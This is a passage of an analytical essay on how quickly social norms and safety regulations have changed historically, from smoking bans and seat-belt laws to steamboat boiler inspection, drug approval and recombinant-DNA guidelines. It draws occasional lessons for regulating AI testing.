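Tolerance of smoking, Roland's example of a norm that changed unusually fast, took decades to fade. British researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed it in 1964. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, about 25% in 1990 and about 12% in 2022. The norm about where people may smoke changed later. The Surgeon General warned in 1986 that smoke harms bystanders, and by 1990 Congress had ended smoking on most domestic flights. Only about one American in six supported a total ban on smoking in restaurants in 1987, but more than half did by the late 2000s. Restrictions and opinion changed together for so long that it's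 hard to tell how much of the change either would have produced alone.

With seat belts, the law changed first. American carmakers had to fit them from 1968, but only about 14% of people were wearing them in 1983. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them, and other states followed. National use reached about 49% in 1990, 71% in 2000 and 85% in 2010, and is now above 90%. Use rose much faster in Britain, where a law took effect in January 1983 and front-seat use went from about 40% to more than 90% within months. These figures show how fast a law can change a habit, but they don't separate people who think it careless to drive without a belt from people who want to avoid a fine.

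The norm against using nuclear weapons developed without any law against their use. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. By 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was already complaining about the taboo and looking for ways to remove it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders came to see such weapons as unacceptable, and that fear of retaliation can't fully explain their restraint. The United States didn't come close to using nuclear weapons in its 1991 war against Iraq, which had none.

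The taboo seems to be weaker among the public. In 2015, 56% of Americans still thought the bombing of Japan had been justified. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about the few officials who would make the decision, so eight years may be a fair estimate of how quickly a norm can take hold in a small group of top officials, but it is a poor guide to how quickly public opinion changes.

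### What separates fast norms from slow ones

A shared wish to abandon the norm seems to matter most. Where people dislike a norm but expect others to enforce it, a pledge or a poll can end it by changing those expectations. But a poll would not help a reformer if it showed that most people were content with the norm. It therefore helps to find out what people privately think of a norm before trying to change it.

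Visible behaviour also helps norms change, because people can only follow a change they can see. Anyone can notice a cigarette in a restaurant, whereas much of the safety work inside AI companies happens out of sight. But visibility can also protect the old norm. When Andreoni and colleagues gave participants faster news of one another's choices, they could see at once that almost nobody else had switched. Fewer people tried to start a change, and only one of six groups switched.

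A tie to religion or a political party usually slows change in a norm, although American opinion on marriage shows that it doesn't always prevent it. How hard it is to switch also matters. Fastening a seat belt takes a second, while a smoker has to overcome an addiction. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a model in which the same campaign can tip a norm, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on the cost of the new behaviour and on how people feel about being better or worse off than others.

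These traits come from a biased sample. Researchers write about foot-binding because it ended, and they pay less attention to norms that reformers have failed to change after a century of trying. The traits are more useful for identifying norms that are unlikely to change than for predicting when a norm that seems likely to change will do so.

How long a norm takes to change also depends on the starting date. Mackie says foot-binding ended "in a single generation", counting from when it began to decline. Even in Tinghsien, it took 45 years from the first pledge society in 1874, and more than 250 from the ban of 1665. Once a norm starts to move, it can change about as fast as people adapt to a new law. But a parliament can set the date a law takes effect, and reformers can seldom do that for a norm.

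## What happens when a rule changes faster than the norms around it?

When a rule is far ahead of the norms around it, people often break it and seldom report others who do. Sometimes, though, a new law convinces people that most others already accept the change, and they change their behaviour. The outcome depends largely on whether enforcing the rule requires help from people who dislike it.

### When law and custom conflict

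Williamson's four levels don't specify what a judge or an official does when law and custom conflict. *Theoretical Underpinnings*, a book chapter on reform in developing countries, sorts the possibilities using a scheme by the political scientists Gretchen Helmke and Steven Levitsky. If law and custom lead to the same result, custom either supports the law or does the law's job where the state is too weak to enforce it. If they lead to different results, people tend to bend a law the state enforces and ignore one it doesn't.

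In Mali, the law gives sons and daughters equal shares of an inheritance, while rural custom can give everything to the son. When a brother and sister go to court, the judge may persuade both to accept Islamic law, which gives her half as much as him, or a third of the estate if they are the only heirs. That is less than the half she would get under the statute but more than custom would give her. In Ghana after independence, civil servants had instructions to follow bureaucratic rules, but most believed they would lose standing at home if they didn't find jobs and favours for their relatives and villages.

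### Why a sudden law can fail

In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) give a mathematical account of why people ignore some laws. One of their examples is duelling, which Louis XIII of France banned in 1626. He and Louis XIV executed officers who fought, but the authorities needed witnesses and participants to come forward, and these people thought duelling honourable. In an article for VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson cite estimates of more than 10,000 duels among French officers in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign.

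In the model, each person chooses how far to go with some harmful behaviour, such as hiding sales from the tax office, and then deals with a partner who has made the same choice. People want to follow their own preference, but they also lose out if their partner behaves differently. Two firms that hide the same share of a sale can keep their books consistent, for example. The cost to each person is:

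*a* × (own behaviour − own preference)² + (1 − *a*) × (own behaviour − partner's behaviour)²

A small *a* means that people care mostly about matching their partner. The law sets a limit on the behaviour. Officials check only some pairs, so they rely on partners to report anyone who exceeds it. Anyone caught pays a fine and has to come down to the limit. A partner who is also breaking the law won't report, because an investigation would expose them both.

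Suppose all firms are alike, each would like to hide 60% of its sales, and *a* is 0.1. With no law, they all hide 60%, and parliament wants to cut this to 20%. The tax office audits a fifth of all pairs, and the fine is 350, in the same units as the costs above. Each new generation of firms deals with the generation before it, and a firm that obeyed the law when it was founded may keep hiding the same share of its sales.

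If parliament sets the limit at 20% straight away, an established firm has no reason to report a newcomer that hides 60%, because a report would force the newcomer down to 20% and leave the two firms' books 40 points apart. Obeying would cost the newcomer 1,600. Breaking the law costs 390 on average, given a one-in-five chance of paying the fine and having to obey anyway, so every newcomer breaks it. The next generation then deals with law-breakers, who don't dare report anyone. A firm that obeyed could report its partner and bring it down to 20% too, so obeying would now cost only 160. But breaking the law would cost even less, at 102, so newcomers keep breaking it.

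Now suppose parliament lowers the limit by five points for each generation, from 55% to 20% in eight steps. Each newcomer has to differ only slightly from its partner, and the same audits and fine are enough to make it obey, though only barely at the last step, which is the hardest. After that, the established firms all hide 20% and would report anyone who hid more.

| Situation | Cost of obeying | Average cost of breaking the law | Choice |
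|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden limit of 20%, first generation | 1,600 | 390 | Break |
| Sudden limit of 20%, second generation | 160 | 102 | Break |
| Gradual tightening, first step (55%) | 25 | 75 | Obey |
| Gradual tightening, last step (20%) | 183 | 195 | Obey |
| Limit of 20% when established firms already obey it | 160 | 510 | Obey |

With the same limit, fine and audits, breaking the law costs a firm 102 when other firms have always broken it and 510 when they have learned to obey. In the full model, where people's preferences differ, the most law-abiding people start to obey a sudden law in the second generation, but a good deal of law-breaking persists.

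Gradual tightening isn't always better. Acemoglu and Jackson prove their result for cases where official checks are weak and people care a great deal about matching their partners, and where people consider earlier behaviour but not later partners. A sudden law can also work if the fine is large enough, which in the example means more than 6,400, about 18 times the original fine. The gradual route takes eight generations, which matters if the harm is urgent. But the model doesn't fix how long a generation lasts. If AI developers revised their testing practice with every new AI model, eight generations might take only a few years.

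In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a higher fine reduces the number of law-breakers, but those who remain break the law by more, because the only partners who won't report them are now the most extreme law-breakers. An overly strict law can also weaken other laws. For example, people who use a banned drug may not report a burglary if they fear the police will search their homes. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest rewarding people who report, or offering an amnesty to law-breakers who come forward. The US tax authority pays informants up to 30% of the money it recovers, and one former banker received $104 million.

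The assumption about reporting has good support, at least for fraud. In 2014 the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips led to the discovery of 42.2% of cases, management reviews 16% and law enforcement 2.2%. The case for gradual tightening has less support, since Acemoglu and Jackson leave empirical tests to later research. They point to smoking bans, which spread step by step from restaurants and cinemas to private offices, but this example doesn't show that a sudden ban would have failed.

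### What the same-sex marriage ruling changed

A law can also change what people think others accept. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, distinguished this belief from people's own attitudes. Before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, they had people read an article about the case. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, more than 1,600 people took part, and different versions of the article gave different forecasts of the ruling. People who read that the Court would probably rule in favour believed other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and they became more supportive themselves.

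The real ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after it. People came to believe that public support was higher and rising, but their own attitudes didn't change. Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that perceived norms shifted among people of different political views. This may be because they take a decision by a trusted court as a sign of what the public thinks.

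The survey is better evidence than the experiment about what an actual ruling does, but it has no comparison group, because the ruling applied to the whole country at once. News coverage and public celebrations may have changed people's impressions as much as the decision did. The Court also sided with most of the public, and a ruling against public opinion might be much less persuasive.

Another study did find a link between law and attitudes. Researchers could compare states because they had legalised same-sex marriage at different times since 2004. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* reports that anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that passed legalisation locally. States that legalise early may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that people accept a rule more readily when their own representatives make it.

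In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, unless the fine is very high, the same law can lead to either general obedience or widespread law-breaking, depending on what people expect of each other. A ruling that convinces people that others will obey could therefore change behaviour without changing anyone's private opinion. Tankard and Paluck measured beliefs, though, and didn't test whether people acted on them.

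### Why the same reform can grow or fade

Over a longer period, a reform can change the culture it depends on. Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, model how the values of elites and ordinary citizens develop alongside the institutions that divide power between them. If culture and institutions are complements, each strengthens the other's effect, and a small reform can grow. If they are substitutes, a gain in one reduces the contribution of the other, and much of the reform's effect fades.

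Suppose a country sets up reliable courts for business disputes. Honest traders may then do better, so more parents raise their children to keep promises, and those children grow up to support the courts. But the courts might also make a reputation for honesty less valuable, because traders can sue anyone who cheats them. Parents would then have less reason to teach honesty, and business would improve less than the reformers expected.

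The model also allows for hysteresis, in which a temporary change has lasting effects, and for swings back and forth. A reform that lasts ten years could therefore still have effects after its repeal, or provoke a reaction that undoes it. The model is too abstract to predict which will happen with a particular reform. But it gives reformers a reason to check whether support for a new rule is growing in its first few years, since early success may not last.

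### Russia's mass privatisation

Russia's reformers counted on private ownership to create support for the laws it needed. According to Williamson, the economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny blamed the economy's inefficiency on political interference and recommended removing firms from politicians' control as fast as possible. They won over managers, workers and local governments by treating these groups' claims to the firms generously. Mass privatisation began in spring 1992, and by June 1994 two-thirds of Russian industry was in private hands.

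Shleifer and Vishny expected the new owners to lobby for courts and laws to protect their property. *After the Big Bang* (2004) quotes their prediction that institutions "would follow private property rather than the other way around". Ten years after the programme ended, this hadn't happened. An owner who doubts that courts will protect a factory next year may do better to sell its machines now, and then has little reason to lobby for stronger courts.

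Privatisation in Russia seems to have worked for small firms, but for other firms it brought serious problems and massive corruption. Williamson partly blamed a theory that treated ownership as decisive. He had objected to the same reasoning in proposals to auction local monopolies. A city can sell the right to run its cable television to the best bidder, but it still has to deal with a winner who later lets the service decline. He thought Russia should have privatised more slowly and selectively, taking more account of how little its legal system could enforce.

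But he was writing with hindsight, and he granted that the reformers had made "heroic efforts" under pressure to act. Defenders of the programme argue that delay would have been worse. Poland privatised more slowly and did well at first, but more than a decade later it still had expensive, unproductive state firms. The Russian case is good evidence that new owners don't automatically create the institutions they need, but weaker evidence that a slower programme would have succeeded, since politicians might have used the extra time to stop it.

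### Transplanted institutions and reversible experiments

Roland argues that copying another country's laws, a tempting shortcut for reformers in a hurry, usually fails because formal rules that suit one culture may not suit another. He notes that European institutions worked well in colonies where European settlers brought their own culture, but much less well in India and Africa. The comparison gives his argument some support, but colonial rulers also governed the two groups of colonies very differently. Many ran African colonies to extract wealth, and institutions built for that purpose might have failed in any culture.

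Since reformers know little about how new rules and old norms will interact, Roland recommends testing reforms locally and avoiding changes that can't be undone. His main example is China, which tested the break-up of collective farms in some provinces before extending it to others. China also freed prices through a "dual-track" system. A steel mill still had to deliver its existing quota at the planned price, but it could sell anything beyond that at whatever price it could get. The mill therefore had a reason to produce more, while factories that relied on cheap planned steel still received it. Keeping the plan in place also made the reform easier to reverse.

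China's economy grew by more than 8% a year over the two decades that Roland describes, while Russia's did badly in its first decade of reform. The two countries also differed in many other ways. Roland points out that China's government was organised by region and the Soviet government by industry, so a Chinese province could try a reform without disrupting the rest of the country. A country that isn't organised by region may find local experiments harder to run.

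Japan's postwar constitution is hard to reconcile with Roland's hypothesis about transplanted institutions. American occupation officials drafted it in about a week in 1946, and it stayed in force without amendment for more than 75 years. The hypothesis is therefore more useful for identifying a risk than for predicting every case, especially since reformers can adapt what they borrow.

American civil rights law is a harder test, because it was sudden and unwelcome to many of the people who had to obey it. Acemoglu and Jackson themselves cite it as an example of law changing norms quickly. Discrimination was common in the South in the late 1950s, and enforcement of the federal laws against it fundamentally changed how people there behaved and spoke, though it didn't end racism.

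The history of southern schools suggests why those laws succeeded. The Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but it left much of the work to local officials and judges. Ten years later, only about 2% of Black children in the South went to school with white children. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government sue school districts and withhold their funding, and by the early 1970s the figure was about 90%. The ruling and the Act conflicted equally with local norms, but the Act depended much less on local cooperation.

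The model can explain this case. If a partner's behaviour harms a person enough, a stricter law reduces law-breaking, because people obey the law so they can report the harm. Black southerners had strong reason to report discrimination, and federal officials now had the power to act. A law on AI testing might lack both advantages at first. A developer's own engineers are the people most likely to notice a skipped safety test, and outsiders may not know there is anything to report.

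## Why did the regulation of past technologies often take decades?

The regulation of past technologies often took decades because lawmakers didn't know what caused the harm, doubted their power to act, or passed laws that nobody could enforce. Companies also resisted, and courts struck down some of the rules. In the United States, steamboat boilers exploded for 36 years before Congress passed a law that clearly made them safer. Even an agency with legal authority can be slow. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration took almost eight years on average to develop each major standard it issued between 1981 and 2010.

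### Steam boilers

In June 1816 a boiler exploded on the Washington, a new steamboat on the Ohio River, and killed several of the crew. The next year Philadelphia's city council asked a panel of experts for advice. The panel couldn't say why boilers exploded, but it recommended testing them and fitting a second safety valve, locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but their laws applied only to journeys within one state.

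In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour, the House of Representatives considered a ban on high-pressure boilers, but the proposal died. In 1830 an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people. The Treasury sent investigators, but steamboat owners refused to help them. The Treasury then paid about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry, and by 1837 they had disproved several popular theories. They found, for example, that a slow rise in pressure was just as deadly as a sudden one, though steamboat men had believed that only a sudden rise could burst a boiler.

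In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Ten weeks later the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers. It required local judges to appoint inspectors, who examined each boiler every six months and gave an "opinion" on whether it was sound. The Act didn't specify a test, and the boat's owner paid the inspector's $5 fee. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that judges struggled to find qualified inspectors because few people understood boilers without having a financial interest in them.

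Seven more explosions killed over 700 people in the eight months before Congress tried again, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. This time Congress wrote the test into the law. Every year inspectors had to fill a passenger steamer's boilers with water under pressure. They tested high-pressure boilers at one and a half times the pressure allowed in service. The law also required gauges and a reliable water supply. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, as the Philadelphia panel had suggested 35 years earlier. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system, as Stein (1992) notes in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

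*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimated the number of explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew on western rivers, to find out whether the laws worked. The rate fell by about four-fifths between the late 1820s and around 1850, as boatbuilders improved their boilers. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law the rate dropped sharply, and in 1853 it was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted for that year and below what the trend predicted even for 1860.

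These results come from a first draft with only eight years of data after the 1852 law. Some of the improvement may be due to a new pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was stopped, since it spread just before the law passed. Still, the contrast between the two laws is large.

Lindsey counts the 1852 law among regulations that failed, mainly because enforcement stayed in local hands. In 1865 the Sultana, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,500 people. Congress put steamboat inspection under a central authority in 1871. But the explosion rate is better evidence of the 1852 law's usual effect than a single disaster, because a law can prevent many accidents and still fail to prevent the worst one.

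The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for compulsory nationwide inspection. In 1880, 170 American boilers exploded, killing 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. After an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Ohio steam engineers had campaigned for an inspection law for years. Two bills failed shortly before an explosion in Canton killed at least 15 people in 1910, and a law passed the next year. Meanwhile, Farm Collector reports, Ohio was said to have become a dumping ground for old boilers that other states had banned, freshly painted to look safe.

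A manufacturer that sold boilers in several states now faced different rules in each. In 1911 the president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), who also ran a boiler company, proposed a single code. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that some manufacturers objected to its limits on steam pressure, and one accused the society of underhanded dealings. The society published the code in 1915 but could not enforce it. The code became binding only as states wrote it into law. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states eventually did.

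### Medicines

In the nineteenth century, Americans could unknowingly buy medicines that contained morphine or alcohol, and some babies died from calming syrups their parents gave them. Members of Congress introduced more than 100 food and drug bills over about 25 years before one passed in 1906. The Act banned false labels, but manufacturers didn't have to show that a medicine was safe or worked. Officials had to find a harmful product on the market and then prove their case. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered false statements about a drug's ingredients but not about what it could cure. Congress banned false claims about cures the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

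In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company tested the mixture's flavour but not its safety, and the mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

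A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress since 1933. It passed in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, with a new requirement that companies give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

The 1938 Act faced its hardest test in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety, which prevented the drug from being approved automatically at the deadline. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given out samples for trials. The Act kept thalidomide off the US market, but this depended heavily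 on one determined reviewer.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the US drug industry since 1959, but his bill was struggling until the thalidomide story reached American newspapers in July 1962. It became law that October. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with what had gone wrong with thalidomide, but the scandal gave Kefauver the votes for a reform he already wanted. The FDA then had to review thousands of drugs it had cleared since 1938, and it was still finishing that work in the 1980s.

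### Electricity

Electric street lighting reached New York in 1880. In 1881, a man in Buffalo died after touching a generator. New York City's fire insurers were by then worried about faulty wiring, and the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, issued wiring rules that year. Insurers charged less for buildings that followed their rules, so owners had a reason to comply without any law. In Britain, an engineers' society published similar rules in 1882.

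Public rules were slower to take effect. In 1884 New York State ordered companies in its largest cities to move their overhead wires underground by the end of the following year, but most of the wires stayed up. In October 1889 a telegraph repairman, John Feeks, touched a live wire and died above a busy Manhattan street while a crowd watched. The mayor ordered dangerous wires removed, but the lighting companies won a court order that stopped the work for two months, until a higher court overturned it. City crews then cut down so many wires that much of New York City went back to gas lamps that winter.

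By 1895 American electricians faced five competing wiring codes. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers met to combine them, and in 1897 they published the National Electrical Code, which many cities and states later adopted as law. Insurers also paid for a laboratory, now known as UL, which tested sockets, switches and wires and, from 1898, published a list of approved products. The main evidence that the code succeeded is its wide adoption, which is weaker evidence than the fall in steamboat explosions.

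The table gives the main dates and places each rule at Williamson's level 2 (formal rules) or level 3 (contracts and organisations).

| Technology | First harm | First rule | First rule that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | 1826: state inspection law (level 2) | 1852: federal law with a set test (level 2) |
| Factory boilers | Early 1800s | From the 1860s: a few state and city laws (level 2) | 1908–1915: Massachusetts rules (level 2) and the engineers' code (level 3) |
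| Medicines | Before 1850 | 1906: federal law on labels (level 2) | 1938: federal law on safety (level 2) |
| Electricity | 1881 | 1881: insurers' wiring rules (level 3) | 1897: national code (level 3), later adopted into law (level 2) |

Electricity got a working rule soonest, and the rule came from level 3. Insurers already had contracts with building owners and lost money in every fire, so they had the means and a motive to act. They had less motive to prevent harm to passers-by, such as those below the wires in Manhattan, and no influence over owners who bought no insurance. Insurance companies inspected some factory boilers for decades, for example, but boilers still exploded at a rate of several a week. The engineers' codes became law, so they also applied to uninsured owners. The EU's AI Act similarly relies on technical standards from outside parliament.

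### How long workplace safety standards take

The boiler, drug and electricity cases all began before the government had clear powers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has measured more systematically how long regulation takes when the government already has them. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. They took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. A quarter took ten years or more, according to Senate testimony by GAO's Revae Moran, reported in EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

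On average, more than half of this time passed before OSHA published a proposal. GAO counted from the first public notice to the publication of the final standard, so the 93 months exclude any earlier campaigning and the time employers needed to comply. The hypothetical AI testing law took 46 months from scandal to changed behaviour. OSHA needed about twice as long just to write a typical standard, under a statute Congress had already passed in 1970.

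The average would be higher if it included standards that OSHA hadn't finished. For example, OSHA began work on a rule for silica, a dust that scars the lungs, in 1997 and issued it in 2016. A witness at the 2012 Senate HELP Committee hearing said the work had begun in 1974. Using OSHA's estimate that a stricter limit would prevent 60 deaths a year, the witness said the delay would lead to nearly 2,500 deaths by 2015.

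However, OSHA is unusually slow. According to EHS Today, it takes 50% longer to issue rules than the Environmental Protection Agency and two to five times as long as other federal rule-makers. GAO found that OSHA's average time to finish a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. This only partly supports Marchant's claim that American rule-making has slowed, though OSHA did finish fewer standards in the 2000s (ten) than in the 1980s (24).

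### What caused the delays

More money could have helped people learn about boilers sooner. The Franklin Institute's experiments were cheap, but the government didn't pay for them until 14 years after the Washington exploded. The findings then spread slowly, because the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. Money can't speed up all research so easily. If a chemical takes 20 years to cause cancer, researchers may have to wait a long time for good evidence.

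Lack of legal authority is a different problem, which research money does little to solve. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) ranks doubts about Congress's power over private property and commerce as the most serious obstacle to the steamboat laws. Urgency can help. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House refused to act until the Moselle exploded. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1824 that Congress could regulate navigation between states, so by 1838 the obstacle was at least partly political.

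Industry resistance often depended on who would pay. Western steamboat owners supported the 1852 law partly because it moved the cost of inspections from them to the government. The largest meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906 after a scandal damaged their sales, provided that taxpayers covered the cost. Public funding can therefore secure some cooperation, though it may also give large companies more influence over the rules. Such funding would have done less to persuade boiler makers who objected to the pressure limits themselves.

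Hurrying can make a rule more likely to fail in court. The fastest standard in GAO's sample took 15 months and tried to update exposure limits for hundreds of air pollutants at once. A federal court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA hadn't shown that each substance posed a significant risk. OSHA can also issue emergency standards that take effect immediately, but courts fully or partly blocked five of the nine it issued between 1971 and 1983. One of the five lowered the limit for asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months of the lower limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA didn't issue another emergency standard until the Covid pandemic, when the Supreme Court blocked its rule requiring vaccination or testing.

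The agency that regulates mines had a much easier time than OSHA. From 1987 to 2012 it issued five emergency standards, and nobody challenged them in court. It has to meet nearly the same conditions as OSHA, but judges review its rules less strictly. Its inspectors also visit every mine at least twice a year, so it knows the industry well, while OSHA covers more than eight million workplaces. Giving OSHA more staff would help it gather evidence, but only Congress could change the standard that judges apply.

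More money would also help with the shortage of inspectors, though not immediately, because finding and training them takes time even when the pay is good. An Ohio factory superintendent who supported the state's boiler law warned that it would need many inspectors, because an inspector had to climb inside the boiler, usually at the weekend, when the boiler was cold. The state offered inspectors $1,800 a year and examined applicants before certifying them.

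GAO also found that changes in officials' priorities caused delays, a cause that the older cases show less clearly. The head of OSHA typically serves about three years, and the average standard takes longer to develop than two heads' terms combined. In the late 1990s OSHA hurried a standard on repetitive strain and similar injuries. It assigned nearly 50 full-time staff instead of the usual five or so, and the standard went from proposal to final rule in a year. Other standards stalled in the meantime, and Congress repealed the injury standard within months.

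Deadlines also seem to speed up the process. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. But Congress may set deadlines for the easiest or most urgent cases, and it excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, so the deadlines themselves probably explain only part of the difference.

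Some delays remain unexplained. Moran told Safety+Health's *A delayed process* that the records didn't show why a standard for scaffolding had taken 19 years.

### What the disasters leave out

Historians remember the Moselle and thalidomide because laws followed them, so these cases make it look as if safety rules always need a disaster. Rules adopted before anyone died attract much less attention, as do harms that never led to a law. GAO's study avoids this bias because it includes every significant standard that OSHA completed in the period, but it has a different one because it leaves out the standards that OSHA abandoned or hadn't finished.

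Disasters can also give a false impression of the danger, which Langlois and colleagues call the "bias of the spectacular". Steamboats were becoming safer per mile throughout the years when the public was demanding action. By their rough comparison, the risk of dying in a boiler explosion was similar to the risk of dying in a car during most of the twentieth century. The 1852 law reduced explosions further, but the earlier decline shows that a technology can become safer even while legislation is delayed.

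The steamboat history is more useful than a list of successes because it includes disasters that didn't produce a law. Explosions in 1824 and 1830 led only to failed bills and a research grant. By 1838, Congress had the Franklin Institute's findings, and one chamber had already passed a bill. Reformers had also drafted bills before the elixir deaths, the thalidomide scandal and the explosion in Canton. This fits the idea that a window of opportunity helps those who have prepared for it, an idea Williamson's list of upheavals didn't test. But a few American cases can't show how often reformers prepared for a window that never came.

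### Would earlier rules have fixed bad designs in place?

Some delay may have been useful, because early rules can fix a poor design in place. An 1824 proposal would have banned high-pressure boilers, which became the standard design on western rivers, where they suited the cheap fuel and scarce skilled labour. Up to about 1832, explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people, although many thought the high-pressure design especially dangerous. A ban would have stopped a useful technology and might not have saved anyone. In 1889 Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, said he would like to prohibit alternating current, which later became the basis of the modern grid.

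Britain passed a rule of this kind in 1865. The Locomotive Act, often called the Red Flag Act, limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the Act for steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but it also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s and kept tight limits on them until 1896. Lindsey reports the common view that Britain lost its early lead in cars because of the Act, but doesn't try to prove it.

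The objection is strongest against rules that ban or prescribe a design. A rule that requires a test leaves engineers freer to change the design. The water-pressure test of 1852 could be used on boilers of many shapes, and the 1938 drug law required evidence of safety without listing the chemicals companies could use. Philadelphia's panel had recommended testing boilers in 1817, before anyone understood why they exploded. Earlier testing would probably have saved lives with little risk of holding back better boilers.

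Regular revision also helps. ASME has kept revising its boiler code, which grew from 114 pages in 1915 to more than 16,000 in 2001. OSHA, by contrast, adopted many industry standards in its first two years and has left most of them unchanged. Employers who follow the latest industry standard can therefore break OSHA's rules, and GAO reports that this discourages some of them from updating their equipment. Slow rule-making can thus discourage the use of newer technology, even though people cite that same risk as a reason to delay rules.

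An AI bill in California had a similar weakness. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that training on that scale would cost about $31 million by 2029, so the law could have failed to cover a model because computing had become cheaper. The bill let a state agency revise the calculation threshold but not lower the cost threshold.

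## What let some safety rules arrive within months or a few years?

Some safety rules arrived within months or a few years because few people had to agree on them, complying was affordable, and much of the preparation was already done. Biologists suspended a type of genetic experiment in 1974 without waiting for a law. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Two other well-known cases were fast only at the end. Negotiators settled the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests in ten days, but governments had been discussing a test ban for eight years, about as long as OSHA takes on average to issue a standard. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came 13 years after the first warning.

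### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories. Berg couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments. In January 1973 he held a meeting on laboratory safety at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

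By that summer another team had put genes for antibiotic resistance into E. coli, where they worked. Worried scientists wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, who asked Berg for advice. Berg met seven colleagues in April 1974, and in July the group published an open letter asking researchers everywhere to pause only the experiments it thought most dangerous until an international meeting had assessed the risks. TIME's *Doomsday* explains that these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

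About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, and most agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, had already set up an advisory committee. The NIH issued guidelines in July 1976, 27 months after Berg's meeting with his colleagues. The guidelines matched the precautions to the risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while the most dangerous needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use a weakened strain of E. coli. Only about one in 100 million of these bacteria could survive outside the laboratory.

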